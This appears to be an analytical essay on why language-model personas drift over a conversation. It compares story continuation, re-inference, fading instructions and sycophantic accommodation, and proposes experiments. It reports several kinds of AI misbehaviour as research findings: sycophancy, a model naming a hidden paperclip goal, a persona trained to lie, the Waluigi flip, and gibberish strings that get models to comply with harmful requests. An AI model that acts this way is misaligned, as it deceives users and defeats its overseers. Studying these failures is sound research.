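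The size of this problem varied between models. On a measure of the tendency to agree, behaviour moved by 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B, 0.12 in Qwen2.5 72B, 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B and 0.04 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Blandfort and Pawar correlated each trained model's predictions with its behaviour before training and with its behaviour after it. The two correlations differed by about .20 in Llama, but by less than .01 in Gemma and DeepSeek.

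The models' gains did not carry over to other kinds of self-knowledge. Training Llama to predict details of its next reply, such as the second word, raised its accuracy on new questions of that kind from 46 to 74 percent. But its descriptions of how it generally behaves hardly improved, with the correlation rising from .18 to .19.

On a test of demographic bias, some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge arose because the models behaved more like other models after training, which made them easier to predict even without their self-reports. Fine-tuning a model on another model's record, in the same format, would help show whether learning about itself changes a model's behaviour or whether any similar training would.

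## Does an expected course of development cause drift?

A persona might drift because the model continues a conversation the way it would continue a story. Suppose the model plays an anxious nurse who spends an afternoon talking to a friend who is patient with her. If the stories in the training data make it likely that she would grow calmer, the model will write calmer lines for her, even though the user never asked for that. On this story-continuation hypothesis, drift comes from the same implicit assumptions about how people change that shape the model's extrapolations over thirty years.

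Other explanations of drift don't depend on an expected course of development, and they call for different remedies. Repeating the nurse's description should help if the description has lost influence, but it might do little if the model treats the description as the point where her story began.

### The persona selection model in full

The hypothesis builds on Marks and colleagues' persona selection model. They claim that a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what users see.

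On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant, so training a model to give a certain reply should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This explains some odd results. A model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German.

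Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that training is unlikely to have rewarded. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a blazer and tie and would deliver the goods in person. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a common example in writing about dangerous AI.

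Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be one-sided, because features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones.

Some behaviour doesn't fit well with the theory that a language model portrays a character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Certain meaningless strings of characters make models comply with harmful requests, though no believable character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network portraying the character badly, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the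 theory harder to refute, because almost any strange reply could count as a poor portrayal.

### What the character may not explain

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. The possibilities range from a network that has its own goals and only plays the Assistant to one that runs the character like an operating system and has no goals of its own.

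One experiment counts against the purest form of the operating-system view, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's text, it gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent. Across 50 variants, the version without post-training stayed near even odds.

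A network might learn to switch between characters, which matters for drift because a transcript of the switch might look like one person changing. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to have Alice lie or to switch to Bob for those questions.

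The network might also simulate a whole story around the Assistant. Marks and colleagues compare this to *Breaking Bad*, a television series about a teacher who becomes a drug lord. An assistant in such a story would be sincerely helpful at first and corrupt later, without having planned it. This is the closest they come to the story-continuation hypothesis, but they present it only as a possibility and give no example of it.

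Under the persona selection model, the text so far determines which character the language model plays. This doesn't imply that the persona develops during a conversation. The story continuation account adds the claim that the character has an expected future.

### An unfinished character

The Assistant may be especially prone to drift because, as nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void*, its creators left so much of its character undefined. Early developers asked a text predictor to write the lines of a helpful AI before any such AI existed, and told it little about that AI's character. In a reply to readers, nostalgebraist adds that people chose some of the Assistant's noticeable traits, perhaps thoughtlessly, and that models filled in the rest. Ko and Geiping connect this argument to drift, suggesting that when no human is in the conversation, an underspecified character settles into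 whatever mode training reinforced most.

Readers of the essay raised several objections. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thinks that post-training outweighs what earlier text implied about AI. Chris Leong points out that companies now write detailed specifications, which leave less to fill in. Richard Ngo replies that people also start from vague ideas of who they are and work out the details later. If so, a vague starting idea alone can't explain drift, because most people remain recognizable through an afternoon's conversation.

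Detailed specifications have not obviously solved the problem. In a later post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist (2026) reports that newer assistants seem less coherent than older ones even though they are more capable. nostalgebraist presents this as a subjective impression rather than a measurement.

One reader of *the void* proposed training an assistant to be a well-documented person, such as Abraham Lincoln. If Lincoln drifted less than the ordinary Assistant under the same training method, gaps in the Assistant's description would be a likely cause of its drift. However, gaps explain only why a character can drift. The direction could depend on several things, including an expected course of development.

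### Learning who someone is, and watching them change

A model can change how it plays a persona without expecting the character to develop. The probability of its next reply can be written as

P(reply | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(reply | character, text)

where the sum runs over all the characters the speaker might be. A model re-infers the character when the text changes the probabilities of the candidates. It portrays development when a single candidate behaves differently later in the text because of what has happened.

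Suppose the Assistant could be either reserved or opinionated. When programming languages come up, a reserved assistant names a favourite 20 percent of the time and an opinionated one 60 percent. The model starts with a 10 percent probability that the Assistant is opinionated. Each reply that names a favourite triples the odds that it is.

| Replies that name a favourite | Probability that the Assistant is opinionated |
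|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 90% |

The persona shifts quickly and then levels off, even though neither candidate has developed. The order of the replies doesn't matter, because the odds are multiplied together.

Re-inference alone would not make a perfectly consistent predictor drift in either direction on average, unless some of the text came from elsewhere, such as a user. If the model writes every reply itself, it names a favourite 24 percent of the time, which raises the probability to 25 percent. The other 76 percent of the time, the probability falls to 5.3 percent. The average stays at 10 percent, even though individual conversations may settle on one character or the other. Post-trained models are not perfectly consistent predictors, so this argument is only a guide to how they behave. Still, a steady average drift in conversations that a model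 writes alone would suggest an expected development or a habit from training.

The same arithmetic weakens an early version of the story hypothesis. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, conjectured that a well-behaved character tends to flip into its opposite and stay there. One supposed cause, listed in LessWrong's *Waluigi effect*, is fiction in which a character turns out to have been evil all along. A hidden villain can behave well for a long time, so good behaviour is only weak evidence against one, while a single wicked act is strong evidence for one. But good replies are common and wicked ones rare, and for an ideal predictor the two effects cancel on average. A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* similarly doubted that the argument would hold for an idealized method of prediction. The conjecture is more plausible if the turn itself becomes more probable as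 a fictional plot advances, because the turn would then be an expected development.

### The rivals and their predictions

Four rival explanations need neither re-inference nor development.

**The instruction gets less attention as the text grows.** For each new token, a network divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens. If it divided that total equally, a 100-token description of the nurse would get 5 percent of the attention in a text of 2,000 tokens and 1 percent in one of 10,000. Leins and colleagues trace this explanation to Kenneth Li's team, which proposed reserving a minimum share of attention for the system prompt.

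**The model matches its tone to the latest message.** It gives an orderly reply to a request for a checklist and an intimate reply to a confession, regardless of what came earlier in the conversation.

**The model accommodates the user.** Post-training rewards replies that people like. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes an assistant that says the evidence supports a claim, then speaks of "debates" after the user hints at disagreement but offers no new evidence. Leins and colleagues cite a finding that more context can make this kind of agreement with the user more common, so accommodation may also grow over a conversation.

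The model reverts to tendencies it learned in training. Each reply becomes part of the text the model continues, so a slight tendency can reinforce itself.

The table gives the predictions in their simplest form. In practice several causes could act together.

| Explanation | What matters in the history | Direction of drift | After a change of topic | Personas that move most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
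| Story continuation | Events and their order | The course the model expects for that character | The change remains | Those with a strong expected arc |
| Re-inference | All evidence about the character, in any order | Towards the character the text suggests | Partial return as new evidence arrives | Thinly described ones |
| Fading instruction | Amount of text since the description | Towards the default persona | No return without a reminder | Those furthest from the default |
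| Latest message | Nothing earlier | Wherever the message points | Immediate return | No particular kind |
| Accommodation | What the user has shown they want | Towards the user's views and wishes | Return if the user's wishes no longer matter | Stubborn or unfriendly ones |
| Trained habits | Enough turns for a habit to build up | Towards the model's usual end point | Brief return at most | Those furthest from that end point |

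### History matters, but not as a plot

The coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied provide the best evidence on how history affects drift. Filler of the same length did not produce the drift that real sessions did, so length alone can't explain it. But the Assistant persona has no written description whose influence could fade, so this result provides little evidence about assigned personas such as the nurse.

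Shuffled and unrelated sessions moved the models about as much as the real ones. This fits re-inference better than story continuation, in which the order of events should matter. The drift also started early and then declined slightly instead of continuing to grow, which also fits re-inference better. In the same model, sessions from Claude Code caused roughly twice as much drift as sessions from Codex CLI, which suggests that the model picks up the voice in the transcript. But coding sessions make poor stories, so shuffling a long argument between friends would be a fairer test of whether plot matters.

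*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis, narrative drift, and gives conditions that would refute it. One is that story-like patterns don't steadily increase as a conversation gets longer. Another is that persona vectors for traits such as subversion and narrative tension show no systematic growth. The measurements of drift in coding don't show steady growth, but they didn't cover these traits. Even an increase would not confirm the hypothesis, because a trained habit of dramatic writing could also produce one.

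### Direction gives little support to an expected arc

The simulated student with ADHD lost most symptoms over 28 messages. This may be because the model portrayed the student as maturing, and simulated people tend to become more conscientious after almost any life event. But fading instructions and trained habits could also explain the loss, since the model's default persona is orderly and attentive.

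The Assistant persona moves in a different direction from the people that models simulate after life events, who become dutiful and less curious. According to Lu and colleagues, the traits furthest from the Assistant on their axis include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. In coding sessions, models become more willing to state opinions. This difference is only weak evidence against story continuation, because a model may expect an AI character to develop differently from a retired teacher.

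The attractor states in conversations between models are evidence for trained habits, since each model tends towards its own end point across topics and roles. A model's favourite ending for its stories could also explain this, but such end points can appear without any character. In a study cited by Ko and Geiping, models that repeatedly paraphrased a text ended up alternating between two versions of it.

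### Recovery and differences between personas

A short reminder of about 78 tokens restored almost all the models in the coding study, and Ding and colleagues detected no decay over the stretches they tested. The student's reminders wore off quickly, but each stayed in the conversation for only one reply, so the two results don't conflict. Fast recovery is hard to explain as story continuation, because someone who has changed should not change back on hearing an old description. It fits re-inference better, since a direct statement about a character is strong evidence, but it also fits simple obedience to the reminder.

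Work on simulated students suggests that how much a persona drifts depends mostly on how far it is from the model's default. To test whether story continuation causes drift, researchers would need to compare personas that are equally far from the default but have different expected futures, and they have not yet done this.

An expected course of development may also cause little drift when the prompt doesn't state it, because models may be poor at inferring it. Song and colleagues found that models portray a character's current stage better when the prompt states the arc than when they have to infer it from the story. However, portraying a character from a novel differs from maintaining a persona, because the novel's author has already decided how the character changes.

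### Why the latest message does not settle it

Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicts most of the Assistant's position on their axis. This at first seems to rule out development as a cause of drift, because a character who has gradually become bitter should stay bitter when someone asks for a recipe.

But a model reads the whole conversation again for each reply. It can infer that the nurse is exhausted and still answer a question about a dosage table in a neutral tone, as an exhausted nurse might. Her exhaustion would show again when the conversation returned to her feelings. The latest message can therefore determine how much a reply reveals of a character that earlier messages established. Lu and colleagues add that the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far, so some of its predictive power comes from earlier messages.

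A simple test is to ask the nurse a personal question after an emotional conversation, change the subject to dosages for several messages, and then ask the question again. If only the latest message matters, her second answer should match the one she gives in a fresh conversation. If it still reflects the emotional conversation, the model has used the earlier text. Distinguishing re-inference from development would take a further experiment.

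### Testing drift against a forecast

The most direct test is to ask a model to forecast how a persona will develop, then check whether the persona drifts as forecast. No published study appears to have done this as of December 2026.

The design requires pairs of personas that start with the same score but have different expected futures. Suppose two nurses both score 4 out of 5 for anxiety, but one has just joined the ward and the other is worn out after twenty years. The researcher asks the model how an afternoon with an encouraging friend would change each nurse's score, and the model forecasts a fall to 2.8 for the newcomer and to 3.8 for the veteran. The researcher then runs both conversations with identical messages from the friend.

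| | Start | Forecast | End if drift follows the forecast | End if drift ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nurse | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Veteran nurse | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

The average is the same in both cases, so only the difference between the nurses is informative. They start equally far from the default, their descriptions are equally long, and they receive the same messages. In their simple forms, the four rivals therefore predict the same change for both. Across many such pairs, the researcher would fit

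difference in drift = β × difference in forecast + error

A β near 1 would mean that drift follows the forecasts, and a β near 0 would mean that it is unrelated to them. With 100 pairs and no real relationship, the correlation between the two differences would have a standard error of about .10, so the test could detect a moderate correlation but not a weak one.

The model should estimate the final scores in a separate conversation, from a third-person description of the nurse and her afternoon. If it wrote out the entire conversation as its forecast, it would be doing the same task twice, and agreement would prove nothing. Models are poor at predicting their own behaviour, so a β near 0 would mean little unless the forecasts were stable under rewording. A model's forecasts should also predict its own drift better than they predict another model's. Otherwise, they may reflect only common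 knowledge about nurses.

The measurement has to capture the direction of change, so trait ratings from people or several judge models would work better than the distance that Luo and Laban compute. The researcher should ask the questions in copies of the conversation, as Ding and colleagues did.

Re-inference could still produce a positive result, because a model might infer from "new to the ward" that the nurse's anxiety was never deep. Changing the order of the messages would help to distinguish re-inference from an expected course of development. A story about recovery is more probable if the friend is harsh first and kind later than if the kindness comes first, whereas evidence about an unchanging character adds up to the same total in either order. The researcher would need forecasts for both orders, and should end both conversations with the same neutral message so that the latest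 message doesn't differ.

Even a good match would only be a correlation. To show that the expectation causes the drift, a researcher could change the expectation. *The Storyteller in the Model* proposes comparing models fine-tuned on texts with narrative arcs against models fine-tuned on neutral texts of equal length. In a more precise test, the researcher would train one copy of a model on stories in which anxious people grow bolder with encouragement, and another on stories in which they grow more dependent. Both copies would then play the same nurse in the same conversation. If both described her equally well at the start, and her drift then matched the stories each copy was trained on, an expected course of development would be a cause of drift in that setting.
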